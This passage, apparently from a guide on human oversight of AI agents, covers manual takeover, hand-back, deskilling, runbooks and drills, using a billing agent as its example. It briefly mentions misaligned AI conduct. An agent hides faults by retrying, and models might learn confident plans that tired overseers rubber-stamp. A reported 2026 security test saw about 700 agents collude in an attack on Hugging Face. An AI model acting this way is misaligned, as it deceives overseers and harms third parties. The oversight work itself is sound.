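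A worker who knows that a lot of cold water is about to flow in switches to manual and sets the valve to 55 percent. Later, with the error still at 1 degree, she switches back. If the stored term is still 38, the controller calculates 40 percent again, and the valve immediately closes by 15 points. To prevent this, the controller has to work out a new stored term from the valve's actual position at the moment of the switch:

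stored term = 55 − 2 × 1 = 53

Now the output is 2 × 1 + 53 = 55 percent. The valve stays where the worker left it, and the controller adjusts it gradually from there.

The valve can also jump in the other direction. If the controller keeps adding up errors while the worker has control, its stored term rises by half a point per minute, from 38 to 68 in an hour. When she switched back, the controller would set the valve to 70 percent, opening it by 15 points. Many industrial controllers avoid both problems by continually matching the stored term to the valve's position during manual operation.

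### Handing billing back to the agent

Like the stored term, an agent's notes carry past information into its next action. On 1 November, the notes show 700 practices billed and 500 still to bill. The operator has since billed those 500. If she restores the agent's permission and it resumes from its notes, it will charge all 500 again.

The agent therefore has to read the current state from the payment company before it acts. Similarly, Liu and colleagues' agent re-reads the saved records at the start of each turn instead of relying on the earlier conversation, so that it can continue after a restart. This helps with hand-back only if the records include what people did in the meantime. Liu and colleagues have not tested a sequence in which a problem pauses the agent, a person reviews it, and the agent resumes or aborts, so their experiment doesn't show how well the agent would continue after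 a takeover.

Before the operator restores the agent's permission to charge, she can test for outdated notes by giving it read-only access and asking which charges it will make next. It should list none for November. If it lists 500, it is still using outdated notes, but it can't yet act on them. A correct answer is weaker evidence, because the agent may later depart from its plan.

She also has to deal with commands from before the takeover. When the payment company refused the agent's charges, the agent's software may have saved them to try again later. If she switches the old permission back on, they could all go through. With fencing, the agent receives token 35 at hand-back, and the gateway still refuses anything that carries 33. Otherwise, she has to empty the list of saved commands before she restores the permission.

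AWS's engineers returned to normal operation in stages. They began to relax the limits on requests for new servers at 11:23 a.m., once the system was stable, and finished at 1:50 p.m. The operator could similarly let the agent bill ten practices on 1 December, compare the charges with the contracts, and then let it bill the rest.

Even a smooth hand-back can return control to a faulty agent. If a controller's temperature sensor reads too low, resetting the stored term prevents a jump, but the controller will still slowly overheat the tank. Similarly, an accurate list of November's payments stops the agent from billing November again, but it doesn't remove whatever made the agent charge customers twice. Until someone has found that cause, the operator should handle the billing run herself and let the agent do only work that doesn't depend on the billing run.

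## How well do people take over after a long time watching?

On 1 November the operator has to find out whom the agent has charged before she can refund anyone. How long that takes depends partly on what she was doing beforehand. If she had billed the first 700 practices herself, she would already know which cards had failed and what she planned to do about them. But she has spent the morning on other work and only glanced at the agent's progress. Researchers who study automation would say she is "out of the loop", meaning that she has watched the automation instead of acting and has lost track of the system's state.

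### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why this happens even to capable people, writing mainly about industrial plants under automatic control. She described a designer who considers people unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, and also has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

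Taking over is hard because it requires an understanding of the plant that takes time to develop. People who control a plant by hand remember both its current readings and what they have concluded from them, such as what the process will do next and what they will have to do about it. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time, so their first decisions rest on very little information.

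When operators take over, something has probably gone wrong with the plant, so Bainbridge reasons that they need to be more skilled and less busy than usual. But manual skill fades without practice, and Mitchell and colleagues expect long use of AI agents to have the same effect. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments. An inexperienced one makes it swing around the target, and then can't easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own corrections.

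Bainbridge cites experiments from 1950 in which even highly motivated people couldn't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the system, and someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Endsley's *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, slides for a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, describes the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 on take-off at Detroit. The flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that add lift at low speed, were in the wrong position, and the crew didn't know about either this mistake or the failure of the automatic warning for it. Bainbridge says that making people write down readings doesn't ensure they pay attention, because they can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

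Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so Bainbridge advises that "automatic systems should fail obviously". If a tank starts to leak, the controller opens the inlet valve a little further and the level stays normal. As the leak grows, the valve keeps opening until it is fully open. The level then drops suddenly, and the operator learns of the leak only when the controller can no longer compensate. An agent that retries failed charges can hide a fault in the same way. The list of completed charges looks normal while each charge takes more and more attempts, and then the payment company blocks the account.

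Her paper is an argument based on other people's studies, and it doesn't measure how much worse a watcher performs. It also applies most to processes that keep moving while a person thinks, such as flying an aircraft. The operator can stop billing by withdrawing the agent's permission and dealing with the charges under way, and then spend half an hour reading the payment company's list.

### Experiments in which the automation fails

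Endsley and Kiris tested the idea in 1995. Their participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and kept varying amounts of control. When the system failed, they had to decide alone. Low awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and participants who had kept an intermediate amount of control did better than those under full automation. Endsley and Kiris attribute much of the loss to a shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

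In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They divided automated work into four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system counted as more automated if it covered later stages or left people less say within a stage. Few of the experiments had reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each one and calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how far two rankings agree. Without ties, it is

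τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If an experiment compares three degrees of automation and people recover more slowly at each step up, the ranking by automation and the ranking by recovery speed put all three pairs in opposite order, so τ is −1. If the two rankings agreed completely, τ would be +1.

| As automation increases | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
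| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation thus tended to improve normal work and worsen recovery. These averages measure how consistently performance rose or fell, not by how much. A τ of −0.34 could come from delays of half a second or of ten minutes. Results also varied: with more automation, recovery got worse in five of the nine experiments that measured it, while awareness fell in five of eleven and improved in two. Endsley and Kiris's experiment found one of the clearest declines, with a τ of −0.84 for both recovery and awareness.

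Onnasch and colleagues found the sharpest change when automation went from interpreting information to choosing actions. In six experiments that covered this shift, the average τ was +0.68 for normal work and −0.90 for recovery. They conclude that people should keep some role in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a return to manual control is a serious concern. But the breakdown by experiment shows that only two of the six measured recovery, and both came from members of the same research team, so the recovery figure is much less reliable than it looks.

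The participants in most of the 18 experiments were students working on simulations. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and that design principles for complex systems should come from observing those systems. This is a fair objection to applying the averages to a power station or a company's cloud account. But it doesn't account for the pattern itself, which Bainbridge had described from industrial plants before most of these experiments took place.

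More automation may not consistently slow recovery. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) had 30 people work on a simulated control task under various levels of automation that sometimes failed. Onnasch and colleagues calculated a correlation (τ) of only 0.03 between the level of automation and recovery in this experiment. Endsley, summarising research on ten levels from manual control to full automation, reports that people recovered most slowly when they could queue up many tasks in advance. This could matter for AI agents, because a person who gives an agent a day's list of jobs and turns to something else is also queueing tasks. They may not know which job the agent is doing when it fails, even though they chose every job on the list.

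Less automation isn't automatically the better choice, since the company gives up some of the normal benefit every month and needs the better recovery only when something fails. Let b be the monthly benefit of the higher degree of automation, p the probability of a failure in a month, and d the extra damage from the slower takeover. The higher degree pays if

b > p × d

Suppose the agent could issue refunds itself instead of proposing them, which would save 200 euros of staff time a month. If the agent fails in 2 percent of months and the slower takeover adds 5,000 euros of damage, the expected cost is 100 euros a month and the company gains. If the added damage is 20,000 euros, the expected cost is 400 euros a month and the company loses. Nobody at a small company will know the failure rate or the added damage precisely, but the owner can usually tell whether a bad takeover would lose the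 company a few refunds or its largest customers.

### Reacting before understanding

A person can often reach the controls long before they can use them well. If a car's automation disengages on a motorway, the driver can grip the wheel almost at once without knowing whether the next lane is free. A test that measures only the time until the driver touches the wheel would record a fast takeover, even if the driver then swerved into another car.

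Endsley describes how this happened to an experienced crew near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. Their Boeing 757 had left Miami an hour and a half late, and they accepted a change of runway during the approach. They typed "R" into the flight computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo. In the computer's database, R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned left, away from Cali. The pilots took more than a minute to notice, then spent several more minutes trying to understand what had happened before turning back towards their course.

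The pilots turned to correct the error they had found, but the aircraft had been descending throughout. They knew their altitude, yet Endsley finds no sign that they knew how close the ground was. Their display showed the programmed route as a clear line, without showing the height of the surrounding terrain. A ground-proximity warning sounded, and then the aircraft hit a mountain.

Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. The crew read the altitude correctly but lacked the other two levels. The scheduling company's operator made a similar mistake on a smaller scale in April, when she read the list of charges correctly but didn't know about the night run.

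A company that rehearses takeovers can therefore record how long the operator takes to stop the harm, for example by withdrawing the agent's permission. It can separately record how long she takes to run billing without making new mistakes, which includes finding out what is due to happen that night. Stopping the harm quickly is useful even if she is slow to get billing running, provided billing can be delayed.

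### Reviewing an AI agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype that lets people work in the agent's browser. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Only the first experiment allowed takeover, and the researchers didn't measure how well people performed after taking control. The results mainly show how well people find an agent's mistakes, which they must do before correcting them.

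In the first experiment, participants ran three tasks at once: putting a pizza in a shopping cart, collecting tuna recipes, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Participants working with the agent got the pizza wrong in one of nine completed attempts, the recipes in five of ten, and the passes in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the correct answer.

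One participant ended up with garlic puffs and fries in an order for pizza. The participant believed the agent's log, which recorded three added items, although the browser showed only two. Someone who left a task running found the long record hard to pick up again on returning. Bainbridge's operators had the same trouble with a plant they had not been controlling.

In the other two experiments, the agent had already finished, so participants judged whether its answers were right instead of taking over. In the second experiment, the researchers compared three ways to summarise a run: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39 percent of the wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 52 percent with the text and 65 percent with the checklist. They also took longest over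 wrong answers with the checklist, about nine minutes on average. Each summary came with different tasks, which may account for part of the difference.

Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's steps had looked reasonable. A flowchart shows whether the steps make sense as a plan, but it may not show a mistake in one of them. At the scheduling company, "read the contracts, calculate the prices, charge the cards" would be a sensible plan even if the agent had read last year's contracts.

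In the third experiment, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record and linked each item to the evidence. They compared this new display with the ordinary one on answers from an agent built on GPT-5. Overall accuracy rose from 73 to 77 percent, too small a difference to distinguish from chance with 12 participants. The published averages imply that participants caught only 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the whole gain came from correct answers, of which they rejected two with the ordinary display and none with the new one.

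When participants caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 without it. When they missed one, their average confidence in the wrong judgment was higher with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. Both results have wide confidence intervals, and the interval for the time saved includes zero. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks reassured people. The marks were based on the agent's record, so the display showed a requirement as complete even when the agent had wrongly recorded it that way.

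These tests may even overstate how well people review in everyday use. Participants knew they were looking for mistakes, and many used their browser to do the task again. Some said they wouldn't make that effort in ordinary use. In a real takeover, the system might also still be changing while the operator inspects it, whereas participants reviewed finished runs.

### When 40 agents ask for help at once

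Even a well-informed operator can attend to only one takeover at a time. Suppose a firm looks after 200 agents for companies like the scheduling company. Each agent needs a person once in 20 hours, and each case takes 12 minutes. The firm receives 200 / 20 = 10 calls an hour, so the average number of busy operators is

10 × 12 / 60 = 2

Two operators would not be enough, because they could never catch up after a busy spell. Four could handle calls that arrive independently with little waiting. If call lengths also vary randomly around 12 minutes, the standard formula for telephone queues gives a 17 percent chance that a caller has to wait, and an average wait of about one minute.

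The calls may not be independent, however. If a bank changes its rules for card payments, 40 agents could stop within the same minute. The four operators take the first four calls and the other 36 wait. If each call takes exactly 12 minutes and the operators answer in order, caller number n waits

12 × ⌊(n − 1) / 4⌋ minutes

where the brackets mean rounding down. The last caller waits 12 × 9 = 108 minutes, and the average wait is 54 minutes. The firm's records from ordinary days would have given no hint of this, since they show four operators who are busy half the time.

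The firm can shorten the longest wait in several ways:

| Response to 40 simultaneous calls | Longest wait |
|---|---|
| 4 operators, 12 minutes per call | 108 minutes |
| 8 operators, 12 minutes per call | 48 minutes |
| 4 operators, 6 minutes per call | 54 minutes |
| 4 operators who find one repair during the first 12 minutes, then need 1 minute per call | 20 minutes |

Finding the common cause helps more than doubling the staff in this example. But one wrong diagnosis could then damage 40 companies' billing, so the operators should test the repair on one company before they apply it to the rest.

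An operator who has never seen the company before may need more than 12 minutes per call. If she needs 20 because she first has to understand its contracts and exceptions, the last of the 40 callers waits three hours. On ordinary days, the average number of busy operators rises from 2 to 3.3 out of four, which leaves little spare capacity. A firm that plans to take over for many customers therefore has to include the time operators need to understand each customer's situation when it estimates the length of a call.

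The agents' behavior while they wait matters as much as the length of the wait. An agent that wrongly charges a card every two seconds could make 3,240 more charges in 108 minutes. If all 40 agents hold their charges instead, most dental practices won't notice the delay. The operators should then answer calls in order of the harm that waiting would cause, beginning with any agent that can't safely hold.

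### Buying time and reducing the task

Bainbridge's proposals for handling failures depend on how much time people have and how much a shutdown would cost. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If the process can safely keep running for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. For faults that cause damage within seconds, as in certain nuclear reactors, she wants a reliable automatic response whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concludes that nobody should build the plant.

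The company can usually pause billing, so it can give its agent a holding state, in which the agent makes no new charges but finishes or cancels those under way. The triggers for holding should be specific, such as any practice being charged twice in one month. The gateway in front of the payment company can enforce the hold even if the agent doesn't detect the problem. Stopping can also cause harm: a driverless car that stops at a junction when the traffic lights fail may block an ambulance, and a booking server that stops accepting requests leaves customers unable to book.

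An earlier warning gives the operator some of the half hour that Bainbridge's operators took to prepare. The warning system has to monitor signs of strain as well as final results, because automation can keep the results normal while a fault grows. For the billing agent, a sudden rise in retries per successful charge would be such a sign. But warnings become less useful when there are too many, and Bainbridge points out that a mass of flashing red lights confuses people. When the company knows the hour of greatest risk, it can have the operator prepare without an alarm. She could read the list of upcoming charges and the scheduler's jobs for 20 minutes before each billing run, so that she would start any takeover with up-to-date knowledge of both.

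A short account of the current state should also speed up a takeover, although the evidence is mixed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final display saved some time but didn't help people catch more errors, and it made them more confident in wrong judgments. The account should therefore draw on the resource itself. On 1 November the payment company's records can show which practices have paid, which have paid twice, which charges are still going through and which commands the agent sent last. The scheduler can show what starts next. The operator needs to know what starts next because of what happened in April, just as the Cali crew needed to know what ground lay ahead. The account should label any explanation that comes from the agent.

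The agent's handover should leave room for the operator to decide for herself. Bainbridge observes that people who follow a computer's advice react more slowly and less smoothly than people who work out the sequence of actions themselves. She cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the work. A list of unpaid practices helps the operator without adding this work, whereas a recommended 40-step repair gives her more to check.

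Finally, people can take over only part of the work. The operator could charge and refund customers herself while the agent continued to add servers when traffic grew. She would have less to understand, and the dentists' bookings would keep working. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets while a person kept the final decision to fire. People responded faster to a monitoring task under this arrangement than under full automation. This result, like the experiments that Onnasch and colleagues combined, supports leaving people some of the decisions during normal work. Neither the 2014 study nor those experiments tested what happens when a person takes back part of the work in an emergency.

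A partial takeover works only if the parts are independent. If the agent still handles expired cards, it may suspend a practice whose payment the operator has just refunded. She can look for such links by checking which records both jobs change. She also has to recognise when a partial takeover isn't enough. Endsley warns of crews who keep reprogramming the automation in the hope of making it work, and recommends training pilots to recognise when to switch to a lower level of automation. A simple rule might be to take back all of billing if the agent makes another wrong charge after her first correction.

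## How are the skill and the access kept working over the years?

An operator who can take over billing from the agent now may be unable to do so two years later, even if her permissions haven't changed. Her skill fades because the agent does the work. The runbook goes out of date whenever the system changes, so one written in February won't mention the night run that the agent set up in March. Credentials stop working when a phone number changes or a colleague leaves with one of the hardware keys. Emergency equipment can also fail while unused. A spare phone's battery goes flat, and a handwheel in a plant may have seized if nobody has turned it for five years.

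Testing whether a person can still do a job is much harder than pressing a button to test a battery. The best evidence on how well such skills last comes from other occupations.

### What airline pilots forget

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

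Airline pilots today fly often, but computers do much of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who had almost 18,000 flying hours on average, in a simulator. Only two said they at least sometimes practised without any automatic aids, yet the group still handled the aircraft well. On arrival they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 15 percent of cases on basic instruments, compared with 8 percent on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance.

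The pilots did worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons and a chart instead of the flight computer. All had learned this method, but none still practised it. Only one pilot completed the flight without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point for breaking off the landing by two nautical miles or more, and three descended below the permitted minimum altitude. They had lost track of where they were and what came next, but they hadn't forgotten how to work the equipment, since nearly all could still tune the beacon.

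The researchers also switched off the fault warnings and blocked the airspeed sensors without telling the pilots. All 16 noticed that something was wrong, but 15 followed the false reading until the stall warning sounded. Half the pilots set off the warning between 4 and 13 times. Those who practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest the training may repeat a few familiar failures. A company that rehearses the same double charge every six months could have the same problem.

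The experiment can't show that automation caused the errors, because it had no comparison group and no earlier scores for the same pilots. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while they flew made more navigation errors, which fits the idea that people keep a skill by following what the automation does. But easily distracted pilots might navigate badly for other reasons. The 1971 study is better evidence of forgetting, since its pilots had reached a known standard before the break.

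### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. Because the centres used it only on some days, the study could compare how the same 19 doctors, who had each already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, performed without AI before and after its introduction.

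In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations done without AI. The confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5.

Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that the extra workload might explain the result. Examinations with AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3 percent of cases, which was also below the earlier rate without AI, although that gap could be chance. Both later rates could be lower because of a heavier workload, different patients, or a loss of skill that the software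 only partly made up for.

A newer trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
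|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while the AI was on. Once it was off, their results were about the same as before they had used it, after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

For the experienced doctors, a fall to about 23 percent is within the statistical uncertainty. The trial therefore makes a loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. It also used different software, and every doctor went through the three periods in the same order, so other changes over time could have hidden an effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Neither colonoscopy study can establish causation. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised trials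 in which doctors switch between working with and without AI.

### Learning a job with AI help

The Polish and Norwegian doctors had learned to do colonoscopies before they used the AI, but the scheduling company's next operator may have to learn billing while the agent is already doing it.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, randomly divided 52 programmers into two groups. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with an unfamiliar software library. One group could use a chat assistant that could write the complete solutions. Both groups then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster on average.

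Because the assistant was assigned at random, the experiment gives good evidence that having it lowered the scores. But it tested how well people learned something new and did not measure whether they would lose a skill they already had. The quiz also came right after the task, so the gap might have grown or shrunk after a month.

Scores seemed to depend on how participants used the assistant. Those who asked for explanations or worked to understand the code it wrote averaged between 65 and 86 percent, depending on their approach. Those who left most of the writing or debugging to the assistant averaged between 24 and 39 percent. The participants chose their own approach, so some of this gap may reflect differences between the participants themselves. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because its members ran into errors and had to solve them alone.

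*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked for it did worse once it was removed. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers and argues that two people can produce the same work with AI even if one has learned far more than the other. In his data, contests that forbid AI appear to select the people who used it alongside practice rather than in place of it. To judge a new operator, a company therefore has to watch her do some of the billing without the agent, because how smoothly billing runs with the agent doesn't show how much she has learned.

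### Does overseeing an agent wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who oversee an agent get less practice at the task itself and slip into approving its requests by habit, so they lose the judgment that oversight requires. They also suggest that if developers treat approvals as signs of success and train on them, models may learn to write confident, simplified plans that tired people approve quickly. This feedback loop is a hypothesis that their position paper doesn't test.

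They suggest that developers of agents could have the user record her own decision before she sees the agent's recommendation. Organisations that use agents could have staff regularly do the underlying task without AI, rotate them between assisted and unassisted work, and make sure that the person who checks an agent doesn't profit from approving its output.

An organisation could also plant known errors in the agent's output and see whether the overseer catches them. At the scheduling company, a colleague might put three wrong prices into the list of charges the operator reviews before billing. If she misses two, she may need a break or more practice. The colleague has to remove the errors before the billing run, and the company needs to be open about the method. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that an employer could misuse it in performance reviews,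 and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. One is that the harm will be modest and temporary, as it was when users learned when to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas a person has to follow an agent's actions as they happen, and that agents are improving too fast for people to adapt. The Norwegian trial gives the objection some support, since its doctors lost no measurable skill. But those doctors still steered the camera and looked at every image themselves, so they got much more practice than an operator whose agent does all the billing.

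Others say better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but point out that a person needs judgment to use an explanation and that a wrong one can mislead her. Tired employees also still need breaks, even with better logs.

The remaining objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. One answer is that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that an agent serving people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail some of them. Manual takeover would be needed even with a reliable agent, because an agent that never makes a mistake still can't charge anyone while its platform is down.

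### Ukraine's grid and Norsk Hydro

Two cyberattacks show how organisations fared when they suddenly had to work by hand. Neither involved an AI agent.

On 23 December 2015, attackers who had broken into three regional electricity companies in Ukraine used the companies' own control software to open circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. The attackers also wiped control-room computers and damaged the devices that carried commands to the substations, so dispatchers couldn't close the breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and power was back within about six hours.

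The substations still had manual controls, and the companies still employed people who knew how to use them. Those people could restore the supply, but they couldn't replace the remote control system. Two months later the companies were still operating under restrictions. This took extra staff time, because people had to travel to equipment that a dispatcher had previously controlled from a screen.

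Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees in 40 countries, had to work by hand for much longer. On 19 March 2019, ransomware, a program that encrypts files so that the attacker can demand money, spread through its computers. The company disconnected its plants from the network and refused to pay. Its smelters kept running with more manual work than usual, but output in the division that presses aluminium into profiles for buildings and cars fell to roughly half in the first days. Journalists credited older employees, some already retired, who remembered how to run the work on paper.

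Invoicing and financial reporting took longer to recover, and Hydro postponed its first-quarter results by more than a month. The attack cost the company several hundred million kroner, or tens of millions of US dollars. The scheduling company is more like Hydro's invoicing department than like its smelters, because the scheduling company's main product is software and its billing consists entirely of records.

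Both organisations also had people who had learned the job before computers took it over. A company that has used an agent since its first day has no such people, so it has to train staff in a manual procedure they have never needed. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies, warns that plant staff who rely heavily on AI may lose their manual skills. It suggests training them to check the AI's output against other sources, such as a voltage reading, a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

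### A maintenance programme

AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* sets out a programme for companies that depend on agents. It begins with a list of every critical process that an agent runs, ranked by how much harm an interruption would do. The processes at the top get runbooks first. At the scheduling company, the list might look like this, with invented limits:

| Process | How long customers can do without it | When people take over |
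|---|---|---|
| Keeping the booking servers running | A few minutes | The agent's platform has not responded for 5 minutes |
| Charging and refunding | A few days | Any practice is charged twice, or charges are missing at 6 p.m. on the first |
| Updating customer records | About a week | The agent has been unavailable for two working days |

Billing brings in the money, but the booking servers come first because dentists notice within minutes when they can't book a patient.

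AWS recommends clear triggers like those in the last column so that staff don't lose time debating whether to step in. Its examples are an agent error rate above 50 percent for 15 minutes and a complete failure of the agent's infrastructure for 5 minutes. The error-rate trigger would work poorly for billing. An agent that charges a card every two seconds makes 450 charges in 15 minutes, so at least 225 could fail before the alarm. A double charge might never trigger it, because the payment company accepts both charges and the agent's software records two successes. The company needs a trigger based on wrong results at the payment company as well as one based on error messages.

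Each runbook should list the trigger, the steps, the credentials or where to find them, a main and a backup contact, the expected duration and the conditions for returning control to the agent. The expected duration matters because an operator who knows that invoicing the 100 largest practices by hand takes five hours can tell customers when to expect their invoices.

AWS says the most dangerous mistake is storing runbooks in a system that depends on the failed infrastructure. It recommends a separate location, with offline copies for whoever is on call. Paper copies go out of date without anyone noticing, so each one needs a date and a person responsible for replacing it. AWS also warns against procedures that only one or two people can carry out. The agent can draft a runbook quickly, but someone who didn't write the billing system should try to follow it, because that person will get stuck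 wherever a step is missing.

Under the programme, operators talk through the steps every quarter without carrying them out, which can reveal a wrong phone number or a missing step. Twice a year, they carry out the whole procedure in a test environment and then correct the runbook. Because a test environment usually has its own logins, a drill with test cards could succeed even if the operator's password for the real payment account no longer worked. The operator should therefore also log in to the real account and make one harmless change, such as charging one euro to the company's own card and refunding it.

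### One takeover a year

Real emergencies happen too rarely to keep anyone in practice. If a larger firm has one real takeover a year and six shifts equally likely to be on duty when it happens, each shift handles one every six years on average.

Many employees will never handle one. If takeovers happen at random, the number a shift can expect in t years is t/6, and the probability that it has none is

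e^(−t/6)

Someone who stays three years has an e^(−0.5), or 61 percent, chance of never taking over from the agent, so their practice has to come from drills.

The number of drills must also allow for the number of shifts. If the firm holds two full drills a year and rotates them among its six shifts, each shift practises only once every three years, even though the firm can say it drills twice a year. Giving every shift two drills a year takes 12. The scheduling company has the same problem on a smaller scale. If three employees share the duty and one of them works the controls in each of the two annual drills, each person gets a turn every 18 months. The others can watch, but like an operator who watches an agent, they get no practice at the controls.

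### Testing the stop and the takeover together

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer reach any system and have stopped all activity. The article also recommends testing agents together when they work as a team. Its example is from July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages during a security test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Testing each agent alone would not have revealed what they could do as a group.

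A company could pass this drill and still be unable to bill its customers, so the exercise should continue after the agent has lost its access. The operator then takes over in the test environment, finds out what the agent has done, finishes the work and hands it back.

The company can then measure the time to regain control, meaning the time from the alarm until the agent can no longer act and the operator has made her first correct change. An invented drill shows why it helps to record the steps separately:

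| Event | Minutes after the alarm |
|---|---|
| The operator sees the alarm | 6 |
| The payment company accepts the agent's last charge | 9 |
| The operator has a correct list of who has paid | 31 |
| She issues the first correct refund | 38 |

The company took 38 minutes to regain control and spent 22 of them working out who had paid. A ready-made report of double charges might save most of those 22 minutes, while a faster stop button could save at most the three minutes between the operator seeing the alarm and the agent's last charge.

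Someone other than the operator should choose each drill's fault and keep it secret. In one drill the agent might charge practices twice, in the next it might use last year's prices, and in another the login service might also fail. The 747 pilots' experience with routine failure training suggests that varying the faults matters, although nobody has tested this for takeovers from AI agents.

### How often is often enough?

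AWS gives no evidence for its quarterly and twice-yearly intervals, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend only that people practise "regularly". Aviation is a rough comparison, because an operator who forgets a billing step can stop and read the runbook, while a pilot in cloud may not have time to. The 1971 pilots had lost much of their procedural skill after four months. Pilots lose the right to fly on instruments after six months of inactivity, but they can go almost two years without flying under the simpler visual flight rules if they carry no passengers.

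For logins and equipment, the company can calculate a sensible interval. Suppose something breaks the manual path λ times a year on average, the company tests the path every T years, and each test finds and fixes any fault. The share of time during which the path is broken without anyone knowing is

1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

If a fault occurs once every two years on average, λ is 0.5, and the results are:

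| Test | Share of time the path is broken |
|---|---|
| Once a year | 21% |
| Twice a year | 12% |
| Every quarter | 6% |
| Every month | 2% |

The earlier comparison of access paths assumed that the manual path was down 2 percent of the time. At the fault rate assumed here, the company would have to test the path every month to keep downtime that low, and a twice-yearly drill would be far too infrequent. A login test takes perhaps ten minutes, so monthly testing would take about two hours a year. After a few years, the company can replace the assumed fault rate with one calculated from its own failed tests.

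No comparable formula exists for skill, but the company can compare one drill with the next. If an operator needed 38 minutes in March and 70 in September for faults of similar difficulty, six months between drills was probably too long for her.

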